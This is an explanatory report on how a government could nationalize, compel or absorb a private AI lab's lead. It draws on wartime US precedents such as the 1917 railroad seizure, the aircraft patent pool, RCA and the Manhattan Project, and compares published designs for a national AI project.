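# How a State Could Take Over a Private AI Lab's Lead: Nationalization, Compulsion and Wartime Precedents

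## What does it mean for a state to absorb an AI lab's lead?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of what is possible. Its lead is the time a rival would need to match what it can do today, usually given in months. A state absorbs that lead when it gains the power to decide what the lab builds and who may use the result. Governments can do this in several ways. Nationalization transfers ownership of the company or its assets to the state. Compulsion leaves the company private but legally orders it to supply, withhold or change something. Soft nationalization, the most disputed of these terms, means growing state control over privately owned labs through rules, contracts, access and security requirements.

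The question arises because companies reached advanced AI before governments did. By contrast, the US government developed nuclear technology from the start, in the wartime Manhattan Project, and later let private firms in under strict rules, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he knew of no frontier AI effort run by a national government. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The leading models come from a few firms in the United States and China, and the two countries have about ninety percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A government that wants to direct such models can start a project from behind, partner with the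 companies or take them over. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists all three as routes to a US national project, meaning AI development that a government directs, whoever owns the assets.

### The parts of a lead

A lead consists of several things, and a government can take some of them far more easily than others. Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, is most like the factories and steel that governments have requisitioned before. Officials can press chip suppliers to change the order of deliveries, or transfer a working data centre from one lab to a rival, which would already know how to use the extra chips. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, says that new chip orders take months or years to have an effect, while existing capacity can change hands in weeks if the receiving lab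 is able to run it.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are easier still to move. They are computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips. But the copy doesn't include the lab's later improvements, and in jhallard's scenario a model handed over on the government's terms falls behind rival commercial models within a quarter. The copy also behaves as the lab trained it to, so a model trained to refuse certain military or surveillance requests will go on refusing them on government computers until someone retrains it. The people who know how to do that well work at the lab.

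Unpublished methods are harder to carry over. Some exist as code and documents, such as training routines, data pipelines, test suites and notes on how performance grows with scale. A government can order a lab to hand these over, but they may not fit a competitor's systems. For example, a technique tuned for dense models, which use all their weights for every word they process, can be worth little to a lab that built its software and hardware around sparse models, which use only some of their weights. Much of the most valuable method is also tacit knowledge, which people and teams hold but nobody has written down. jhallard describes training runs that succeed or fail for reasons the staff cannot at first explain.

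That leaves the state dependent on the staff. It can offer them money and put pressure on those who hold visas, but it has no good way to make researchers stay and try hard. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers move freely between labs, and many of the most senior are already rich. Money alone was also not enough for Meta, which hired top researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but by early 2026 had still not regained a place beside the leading US labs. Meta's trouble may have many causes, but it suggests that a buyer can hire people one by one and still not get whatever made them productive together.

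The rest of a lab's lead comes from its customers and data. Users of a popular model provide feedback, which the lab uses to train the next model, and revenue, which helps it raise money for more chips. A government can copy the data a lab has already collected, but it cannot order businesses and consumers to keep using the lab's models. jhallard expects some to leave if the lab is fighting with the state or has slowed down under state supervision.

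| Part of a lead | What a state can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Redirect orders, buy or seize sites | Little, apart from the skill to run them |
| Weights | Copy them or order their handover | The next model |
| Unpublished methods | Order the handover of code and documents | Tacit knowledge |
| Staff | Hire them, or press them through visas and clearances | Willing effort, and teams that work |
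| Customers and data | Copy stored data, become a large customer | Other customers' continued use |

This account is one insider's judgement, based on an invented scenario, and jhallard identifies the assumption most likely to fail, which is that labs will keep depending on irreplaceable researchers. Labs are automating their own research. A lab that depends on 200 such researchers stops functioning when a government puts pressure on it. A lab in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research looks more like a defense contractor, which Washington has decades of experience dealing with. As automation increases, more of the lab's lead consists of weights and compute, which are the parts a state can take.

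### A firm's lead and a country's lead

Who holds a lead matters most to people who expect an AI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability, especially one in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They disagree about how fast it would be and whether one actor could pull far ahead of everyone else. If capability doubles every six months, a lab six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead amounts to six doublings, which makes the lab 64 times as capable. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because capability has no agreed unit and rivals can copy. jhallard thinks a weak form of this effect already exists, because better coding models help a lab's programmers build the next model sooner. Yet in early 2026, US labs were still overtaking one another for the top places within weeks, and jhallard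 estimated that they were about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors.

One of those figures measures a firm's lead and the other a country's. A government that absorbed one American lab would be a few weeks ahead of that lab's domestic rivals, but if it could direct every American lab, it would have the country's full lead over the next country. A state that absorbs labs can therefore have a longer lead than any company had.

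An AI lab must obey laws it did not write, and it faces competitors and courts. A state that absorbed the lab's lead would hold it along with the power to write laws and command an army. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) grants that a national project may be the most secure option, because a state can impose strict checks on personnel, buildings and networks. It also warns that such a project would concentrate power in a way that could undermine democracy, and that other states would fear its use against them.

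Bostrom also points out that Americans are only about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a US national project would give the other 95.8 percent no ownership and no say. He measures this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same share, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans held equal stakes in the project and nobody else held any, the world's coefficient would be about 0.96 (one minus 0.042). He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's company shares, which is slightly more equal. This comparison favors private labs only if their shares are spread as widely as shares in general, and the shares of a company that isn't publicly traded are not. It is also generous to assume that Americans would have equal influence over a national project, since even Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know of the Manhattan Project until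 Franklin Roosevelt died.

### Ownership and control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay, argues that the word "nationalization" hides what governments and labs are contesting: custody, release authority, access and the final right to decide. Custody means possession of the weights, including whose servers hold them and who guards those servers. Release authority is the power to approve or delay a model's public release. Access covers who may use the model once it exists. The final right to decide matters when developer and government disagree about a use, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

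None of the four has to go with legal ownership. The US government owns and directs Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, but a subsidiary of the company Honeywell manages and operates it day to day under contract. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by an employee of that subsidiary, describes the ownership and the contract in its acknowledgements.

A state can also control a lab without owning it. According to Bostrom, a host government can leave the company with its private shareholders and still block a product, halt the development of more advanced models until they meet safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that if the government monopolized the necessary compute, nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model, which would resemble nationalization even though no company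 had changed hands.

A state can also own part of a lab without controlling it, because control depends on the rights attached to a stake as well as its size. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five percent public stake in the leading AI companies. Such a stake gives a government little influence if every share has one vote, but it can be decisive if some shares carry more votes than others. Bostrom gives a hypothetical example in which one class of share has a single vote and another has 1,000. If a government held five shares of the second class and private investors held 95 of the first, the government would have 5,000 of 5,095 votes, or 98 percent.

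### The ladder of control

The Cairo Review divides state control into increasingly intrusive stages. The least intrusive is visibility, which in practice means that labs report to the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. President Trump later revoked the order.

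The next level up is conditional permission, under which the lab may train, release or export a model only on terms the government sets. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

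Operational integration ties the lab into defense and intelligence work through classified versions of its models, secure facilities and priority government access to computing capacity. The Cairo Review gives the example of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

The highest level is state ownership. No US lab is state-owned, and the nearest precedent is the federal government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. R Street, a free-market think tank that opposes all such plans, cites reports of preliminary talks between officials and firms including OpenAI and Anthropic, although PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) contradicts this for Anthropic.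 A stake would outlast the administration that acquired it. Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) reports that progressives are already weighing how they would use the government's existing holdings in private companies.

Some proposals call for full nationalization. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving AI, which he likens to a weapon of mass destruction, in the hands of oligarchs. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes splitting each lab in two, with research run like a national laboratory and compute run like a water or power utility. Given the parts that make up a lead, the compute half looks much easier to carry out than the research half.

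Governments do not have to take these steps in order. On June 2, 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Trump signed an order asking labs to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day review. Later that month, the Commerce directive imposed conditions on one lab while reporting remained voluntary for all of them.

### The soft nationalization thesis

The idea that state control would grow gradually, one lever at a time, took shape in 2024 in response to predictions of a new Manhattan Project for AI. Its proponents argue that the US government will tighten its hold on private American labs as its security worries grow, because those labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of military power, and the government treats technological superiority as a top priority. It has many levers for this, and can use each lightly or heavily. For compute, the options range from requiring reports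 of large clusters, through caps and permits, to state ownership of the clusters. For shareholding, they range from a minority stake, through a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, to a full buyout.

According to the thesis, some mix of these levers will nearly always satisfy the government, and it will keep full nationalization as a last resort. Buying the labs outright would be enormously expensive, and some are embedded in companies worth trillions of dollars. A takeover would also invite years of litigation and might weaken the competition that produced the American lead. The proponents allow for exceptions. In one of their scenarios, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design targeted viruses, and the government buys the whole firm and bans private research of that kind.

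Critics answered that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as a normal technology. They argued that a government that truly feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would get past the legal and financial problems and fully nationalize the labs, or do something indistinguishable from it. The proponents replied that a government wants particular kinds of control, such as over cyber operations or weapons, and can get them without the burden of owning a consumer business. They added that officials might take three to five years to become as alarmed as AI safety researchers are, and would already use some measures short of full nationalization during that time.

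A separate complaint was that "soft nationalization" is too broad a label. Most American industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls them nationalized, so using one term for both safety reporting and government-appointed directors blurs a real difference. The proponents largely conceded this. R Street has since made the term less clear by applying it to equity stakes and profit-sharing, which sit near the top of the Cairo Review's ladder.

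Events up to the end of 2026 fit the view that the state takes control gradually. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that soft nationalization was under way and formal nationalization was not close. It expected private ownership to last unless a sudden jump in capability changed the politics. Critics of the gradual view rest their whole case on such a jump. The two camps differ mainly over how likely it is, and whether it would come before measures short of formal nationalization had given the US government what it wanted.

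## How did governments take over industry in the two world wars?

The two world wars are the best test of whether frightened officials would take over an industry outright, because US officials then had both the fear and the emergency powers to do so. The government took possession of the railroads, the radio stations and dozens of factories and mines. But it left existing managers in charge of most of industry, and returned the railroads and private radio stations within three years.

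Governments used four types of methods. In a seizure, the government took possession of a business and ran it, usually without taking ownership. Under direction, companies kept their plants, but officials told them what to make and decided who got scarce materials first. A patent pool opened rival companies' inventions to all its members for a set fee. Where an industry did not yet exist, the government started a state project and hired contractors to build and run it.

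### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

By the end of 1917 American railroads could not carry the traffic the war required, and their skilled workers were leaving for arms factories or the army. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads by proclamation on December 26. An army funding law of August 1916 had already given him the power to do so, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*. The system had some 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

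A new federal agency, the US Railroad Administration, ran the lines as a single network. Wilson put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge, and a railroad executive, Walker Hines, succeeded him in January 1919. Burns, in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, describes the arrangement as a rental in which the government never took ownership. The government suspended the antitrust laws for the railroads and bought more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 locomotives for $380 million, all in standard designs that any line could use.

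Three months after the takeover, the Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) allowed each company yearly compensation of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government kept any income above that and set aside $500 million for running costs and compensation. A company that rejected the offer could still draw up to 90 percent of the estimated amount while it argued its case, first before three referees and then in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the United States. The government also had to return the lines in about the same condition as it had found them.

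The act limited federal control to the war and at most 21 months after the formal peace, and it expressly left open who should own the railroads in future. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts that McAdoo asked for five more years of federal control soon after the fighting stopped, because he doubted that private owners would make the large investments the lines needed. His request failed, and the companies took their lines back on March 1, 1920, with six months of guaranteed profit and a promise of more than $530 million in federal money.

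According to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*, the lines ran efficiently under federal control and benefited from new construction. The takeover cost taxpayers more than $1 billion in total, including the difference between what the railroads earned and what the government had promised their owners. The agency that ran the railroads then spent years settling accounts and closed only in 1939.

### Montgomery Ward and the plant seizures of the Second World War

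During the Second World War the US government seized plants, mines and transport lines dozens of times, mostly to end or prevent strikes. It aimed to keep production going while it imposed a labor settlement that the company or the union had refused. A seizure could change very little inside the plant. In one order, Roosevelt told the secretary of war to let the existing managers carry on as far as possible.

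Montgomery Ward, a Chicago mail-order and retail company, tested how far this power reached. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, over the company's union contracts. The union went on strike on April 12, 1944, and on April 25 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the secretary of commerce to seize the company's Chicago facilities. *FDR seizes control of Montgomery Ward* describes how troops carried Avery out of his office. The government gave up possession in May, after the workers voted to keep the union.

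The legal basis was weak because a 1943 law let the president seize facilities equipped to make or mine things useful to the war, but Montgomery Ward mainly sold household goods. Roosevelt relied instead on his general powers as president and commander in chief, according to Lawfare. He used the same argument when the dispute returned. By December the company was rejecting decisions that covered workers in ten of its stores. Four were around Detroit, where a strike had begun and might have spread to war plants, according to a Roosevelt statement published by The American Presidency Project. This time he sent in the Army, which already held a Ward factory in Springfield, Illinois.

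A federal district judge ruled the December seizure unlawful in January 1945, and an appeals court reversed him in June. The Army returned the properties that October, before the Supreme Court could decide the case, so the courts never settled whether a president could seize a company with such a loose connection to the war. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected President Harry Truman's claim to a similar power over the steel mills.

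The seizure orders also left compensation largely to later lawsuits. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $2,200 to Pewee Coal, whose mine the government had seized in 1943. The award covered losses from labor costs the government had accepted while in charge. Under the ruling, a government that takes over a business, even briefly and on paper, may have to pay for the losses it causes.

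### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

The Wright-Martin company had paid more than $1 million for the Wright brothers' patent on keeping an aircraft level in flight. In December 1916 it demanded a royalty of 5 percent on every aircraft its rivals sold, and at least $10,000 a year from each manufacturer. Glenn Curtiss's company was also charging for its patents. The Army and Navy wanted thousands of aircraft and asked for help from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a small federal research body that later became part of NASA.

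The committee first gained leverage over patent owners. One member proposed a law to force them to grant licences, and in March 1917 Congress provided $1 million to buy the basic patents or condemn them (force their sale). As NASA (2024) recounts, the committee told manufacturers that it would use legal action only as a last resort and preferred a pool like the one carmakers already had. Each pool member would pay $200 per aircraft, of which $135 would go to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association that ran the pool.

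On those terms, Wright-Martin would have earned back its $1 million after about 7,400 aircraft. The committee expected the military to need 4,000 a year, so this would have taken less than two years. Then the United States entered the war, and Allied missions arrived to discuss ten times as many aircraft, so the committee capped the two companies' total royalties at $2 million. The final agreement also let the government have one company build another's design, for a royalty of 1 percent of the purchase price. The pool opened in July 1917 under a private body, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, and soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. The government never spent its $1 million. It halved the royalty in 1918, and the pool lasted until 1975.

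Historians disagree about whether the patent pool solved a real problem. *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) argues that patents had not blocked production at all, and that officials invented the crisis so that the government, as the main buyer of aircraft, could force down the price of inventions. Their summary for Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014), notes that Wright-Martin ended up with about 1 percent, while Congress in the same year treated 5 percent as fair for patents owned by enemies. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015) disputes one of their main claims.

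The Army's orders don't fully fit either account. It ordered only 59 aircraft in the eight years before 1916, so weak demand had held the industry back more than patents could have. But in 1916 it ordered 366 and received only 64, so there was also a problem with supply. Katznelson and Howells found that patenting fell and aircraft sales barely grew in the decade after the pool began, though the end of wartime orders could explain much of that. Either way, the pool gave the government cheap access to the whole industry's inventions without owning a factory. Small inventors complained for years that it favored large companies.

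### Radio and the founding of RCA

The US government seized control of radio in the First World War, and the takeover ended with the creation of a new private company. On April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany, Wilson used a 1912 radio law to put the Navy in charge. *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), in the Office of the Historian's collection, gave the Navy every station it needed and let it close the rest. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy took over 59 commercial stations, in addition to the 55 it already had.

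The Navy then began to buy stations outright. In May 1918 it paid $1.6 million for the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company, whose representatives had warned that the British-controlled Marconi company wanted them. It also bought Marconi's coastal stations in the United States. The New York Herald (1918) reported that these purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels hoped to create a permanent government radio monopoly, but members of Congress were angry that he had bought the stations after a House committee declined to approve such purchases. The committee unanimously shelved his monopoly bill in January 1919 (Howeth 1963, *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*). The Navy returned the stations it had not bought to their owners on March 1, 1920.

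The Navy also had to deal with patents, because no manufacturer owned enough of them to build a complete radio set legally. In March 1918 the Supreme Court ruled that companies supplying the Navy were liable for infringement, and the companies threatened to stop work. Within weeks Roosevelt, then acting Navy secretary, accepted liability on the government's behalf. In July Congress passed a law that let patent owners sue the government for payment but not stop production. After the war, according to *The Navy and the Patent Situation* (Howeth, 1963), an official board reviewed $40.4 million of radio purchases and recommended awards of $2.87 million, or about 7 percent. Congress left the claims to the Court of Claims instead, and the government eventually settled nearly all of them.

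The most unusual step came in peacetime. General Electric had built the Alexanderson alternator, then the best transmitter for sending messages across oceans. British Marconi offered about $4 million for 24 of them and the exclusive right to use the design. In April 1919 two naval officers persuaded General Electric's directors to refuse, by appealing to their patriotism and mentioning the president's interest. General Electric now had no customer for a product that had cost over $1 million to develop, so the officers suggested that it set up an American radio company. They also offered to help it obtain a legal monopoly from Congress, but Daniels would not commit himself, and General Electric set up the company without one.

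General Electric bought the British stake in Marconi's American subsidiary and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. RCA's rules allowed only US citizens to be directors and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voting stock. An admiral attended board meetings to present the government's views. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, credits this arrangement with ending foreign domination of American radio. He was a retired Navy captain writing the Navy's own history, but he also records that RCA soon began to act like a monopolist. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against it in 1930.

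### Directing the car industry

According to the U.S. Army's account of mobilization, the Army and Navy bid against each other for materials and factory space in the First World War, which raised prices. Roosevelt tried to avoid this in the next war by creating the War Production Board, led by former Sears executive Donald Nelson, in January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Laws passed from 1940 to 1942 let officials put military orders ahead of civilian ones and ration materials such as steel and rubber. The Defense Production Act later gave presidents similar powers.

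The goals for 1942 were 60,000 planes, 45,000 tanks, 20,000 antiaircraft guns and 8 million tons of shipping, according to the government booklet *Conversion*. *Converting Industry*, another wartime government text, explains that the country could build only so many new plants and had to turn existing ones over to war work. The War Production Board stopped production of civilian cars in February 1942. Carmakers kept their companies and their managers, and the government paid them through contracts that either covered their costs plus a fee or set a fixed price. It often paid for new buildings and machines as well. At Willow Run in Michigan, Ford ran a government-financed plant that built more than 8,600 bombers.

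Conversion to war production was slow at first, even for the world's best mass producers. The United States made about 48,000 aircraft in 1942, well short of its goal, but about 96,000 in 1944. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history, prewar surveys of factories had been a poor guide to what they could deliver because a company making an unfamiliar and complicated weapon first had to solve serious problems, above all with its tools. The War Department had been asking since 1927 for money to place small trial orders, so that manufacturers could learn to make such weapons before a war began.

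The effort also depended on heavy public spending. US military spending rose from 1.6 percent of the economy in 1940 to 32.2 percent in 1943, according to Socialist Project's *System Change, Class War, and the WW2 Economic Conversion Experience*. Manufacturers accepted government direction partly because the government had become their main customer. When the orders ended in 1945, carmakers returned to making cars, and the War Production Board closed that November.

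### Synthetic rubber and the Manhattan Project

Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90 percent of its natural rubber. Some American companies knew how to make synthetic rubber, but hardly any made the kind needed for tires. The government paid for a new industry through the Rubber Reserve Company, which a federal lending agency had set up in 1940. It spent about $700 million on some 50 plants and kept ownership of them. Rubber, oil and chemical companies ran the plants for a fee and agreed to share their patents and technical information. Output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from a few hundred tons in 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. The government sold most of the plants to private companies in 1955.

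The Manhattan Project began with the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Federal committees paid for university research from 1940, and in 1942 the Army took over, using its wartime contracting powers and money that most members of Congress did not know about. General Leslie Groves ran the project from that September. It cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom worked for contractors. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

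DuPont, a chemical company, designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, so it asked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents from the work. It had never built a reactor, but it knew how to turn laboratory chemistry into large plants. The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, about a year and a half after work on the site began. General Electric replaced DuPont in 1946. A civilian agency took over the whole complex in January 1947, under a law that kept atomic technology secret and under government control.

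The US government owned the factories, reactors and laboratories at the Manhattan Project's new sites from the start. It bought uranium ore from a Belgian mining company and forced farmers and small towns to sell land for the sites, but no private company had a bomb programme for it to take. The project was therefore not a nationalization in the ordinary sense of the word, although people who want a Manhattan Project for AI and people who fear one often describe it that way.

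A better argument for calling the Manhattan Project a nationalization is that the state took control of the technology before a market for it existed. The project hired many of the country's leading nuclear physicists and put their work under military secrecy, and after the war Congress stopped private companies from building their own nuclear industry for years. A government could not do the same with AI now, because the labs already own the models, employ the researchers and sell to the public. It would have to take these things from the labs or compete with them.

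### How an AI lab compares

| Case | Type | Legal basis | Who ran it | Payment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–1920 | Seizure | 1916 army funding law | Federal agency | Based on average past income | Returned to owners |
| Aircraft patents, 1917–1975 | Patent pool | Agreement, under threat of forced sale | Private association | Capped royalties | Antitrust settlement |
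| Radio, 1917–1920 | Seizure and purchase, then a private company | 1912 radio law | Navy | Purchase prices and patent awards | Stations returned, RCA founded |
| Car plants, 1942–1945 | Direction | Wartime priority laws | Carmakers | Contract prices and fees | Return to civilian work |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945 | Seizure | President's war powers, disputed | Commerce Department, then Army | Left to later claims | Returned to owners |
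| Synthetic rubber, 1940–1955 | New state project | Federal lending and war powers | Private contractors | Operating fees | Plants sold |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | New state project | Army war powers | Army and contractors | Costs plus fees | Civilian agency took over |

The seizures with the firmest legal footing rested on laws that Congress had passed in peacetime for particular industries, such as transport and radio. No equivalent law names AI labs. A president who seized a lab today under general war powers would be closer to Roosevelt's position in the Montgomery Ward case, and the 1952 steel ruling would also weigh against the seizure.

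Most of these measures also needed a war, and the exceptions were the gentler ones. The government got its leverage over aircraft patents a month before it entered the First World War, and the Navy helped create RCA after the fighting had stopped. Rivalry with China might be enough to justify similar bargains with AI labs, but it is a much weaker basis for the government to run a lab.

Payment for an AI lab would be harder to settle than it was for the railroads. Railroad income changed slowly, so a three-year average was a reasonable guide to what the owners were giving up. A lab can lose money for three years while its value rises by many billions of dollars, and the railroad formula would give it nothing. The 1918 act did let the president agree on a different sum where a company's past earnings were plainly an unfair measure, such as when its business was still undeveloped. Nearly every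 frontier lab could claim that exception, which would leave the payment to bargaining or the courts.

It would also be hard to give a lab back. A railroad returned in good repair after 26 months was still worth much the same. If jhallard's estimate of a seven-month American lead is right, a lab that stood still for 26 months under federal control would be far behind even its Chinese rivals. The government could also keep a copy of the weights, and staff who had left might not return. Patent pools would be a poor model for AI labs too. Patents are public, so the aircraft makers needed only permission to use one another's inventions. AI labs keep their best methods secret, so pooling them would mean teaching those methods to competitors.

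Of the four types, direction of private firms most resembles what the US government did to AI labs up to 2026, when it imposed reporting rules and licence conditions but left the companies' owners and managers in place. However, many of the AI measures restrict what a lab may release, whereas the government paid the carmakers to make something new. The RCA case, which involved a blocked foreign sale, limits on foreign shareholders and a government representative in the boardroom, is a close parallel for proposals that stop short of ownership. Senator Sanders's half-ownership plan goes further than any of these cases, since the government took no shares in the railroads, the carmakers or RCA.

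Schneier on Security's proposal to run AI research like a national laboratory most resembles the contractor model of the Manhattan Project. That model worked in 1942 partly because no company was offering physicists more money to build the same thing. A new federal AI project would have to hire from the private labs and compete with them for chips, unless the government first used one of the other methods to make them cooperate.

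## How could several labs be merged into one national project?

Most published plans for a US national AI project would hire the private labs or bring them into the project rather than compete with them. The four plans that have shaped the American debate since 2024 all rely on the companies' researchers, and none requires the state to buy the companies' shares.

### Four published designs

The best-known plan comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that US officials will see superintelligence as a military technology and will have some form of government project running by 2027 or 2028. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). A joint venture of cloud companies, labs and the government might then develop superintelligence, on terms like those Boeing and Lockheed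 Martin have with the Pentagon. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Under this plan, private owners would keep their companies while national security officials directed the work. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology for the 707 airliner. He does not work out the details, including how the partners would divide the venture and what would happen to a lab that refused to join.

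In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of 32. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the goods they need. But it named no owner or director, and did not say what would happen to labs without a contract. The proposal is closer to a very large purchasing programme than to the government-owned factories of the 1940s.

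*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives a far more detailed plan. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, from lab researchers to former special forces operators. They would put the Energy Department in charge, with help from the intelligence agencies, because it has experience with supercomputers, energy and secure sites. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, thought officials would manage such a project badly day to day. The labs would therefore do the research while the department supervised from a distance, with close oversight of security, control of the AI systems, and the chain of command.

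The Gladstone plan would combine private and government funding. Cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending. Harris and Harris expect the project to cost significantly more than that every year. They want private investors to keep paying for more capable models in return for the profits from any model the project can sell securely. If the labs merged, the project could divide this revenue according to each lab's market value at the time. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, since investors have little reason to. This public funding would not expire at the end of the fiscal year, so a budget fight in Congress could not halt the work.

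Security needs would also determine where the project was built. Teams studying existing data centres told Harris and Harris that, on early evidence, the sites could not resist a foreign state. One former operator described an attack costing under $30,000 that could close a $2 billion data centre, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. The project would need new data centres, far from cities and with vetted staff. Much of the evidence for this is anonymous or redacted, so readers cannot check it. If it is right, merging the labs but leaving their models in the present buildings would not make them safe from China.

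*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes such a merger. In one of its two endings, a fictional American lab called OpenBrain loses its lead over China while it replaces a model it cannot trust. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the next five US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This works because the companies' leaders have already agreed to accept token payments and not to sue, in return for joining OpenBrain with much of their staff. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. *AI 2027* does not recommend this course, and expects that it would be a legal and political nightmare if the executives resisted.

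| Design | Who owns the project | Who directs it | What becomes of the other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Companies, perhaps through a joint venture | National security officials | They merge, then sell civilian products later |
| US-China commission | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harris and Harris | Public-private partnership | Energy Department supervises, labs do the research | They may merge and share revenue by market value |
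| AI 2027 | The leading lab | Committee of executives and officials | They close their projects and sell their compute |

### What the Genesis Mission joins together

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. He directed the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform and to use AI on that platform for research in fields such as energy and materials. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

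The mission therefore joins the government's computers and data, and makes the department a shared partner of rival labs. It does not merge the labs, which keep their owners, staff, model weights and training code, and continue to compete.

The government's machines are also small compared with the labs'. Equinox, one of a series of new Energy Department supercomputers, was to have 10,000 AI chips, according to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Companies agreed to help pay for the government's new machines in exchange for time on them. A national project on the scale that Aschenbrenner imagines would instead need the government to gain access to the companies' chips.

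### Ways to join the labs

In a brokered merger, officials persuade the owners of several labs to exchange their shares for shares in one company. The closest American precedent is the Navy's part in founding RCA in 1919, although RCA bought out a foreign-controlled firm and did not unite the leading American ones. The owners would first have to agree on what each lab is worth. If three labs were worth $500 billion, $300 billion and $200 billion, their investors would receive 50, 30 and 20 percent of the revenue under the Gladstone formula. But Google DeepMind has no market value of its own because it is part of a much larger company, and every lab would want the valuation date set just after its best model came out.

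A joint venture would leave the parent companies intact. Each would lend staff, license its methods and supply compute to a new company in return for a share of it. This is easier to set up and undo than a merger. However, a parent that expects to compete again in a few years has good reason to withhold its best people and unpublished methods.

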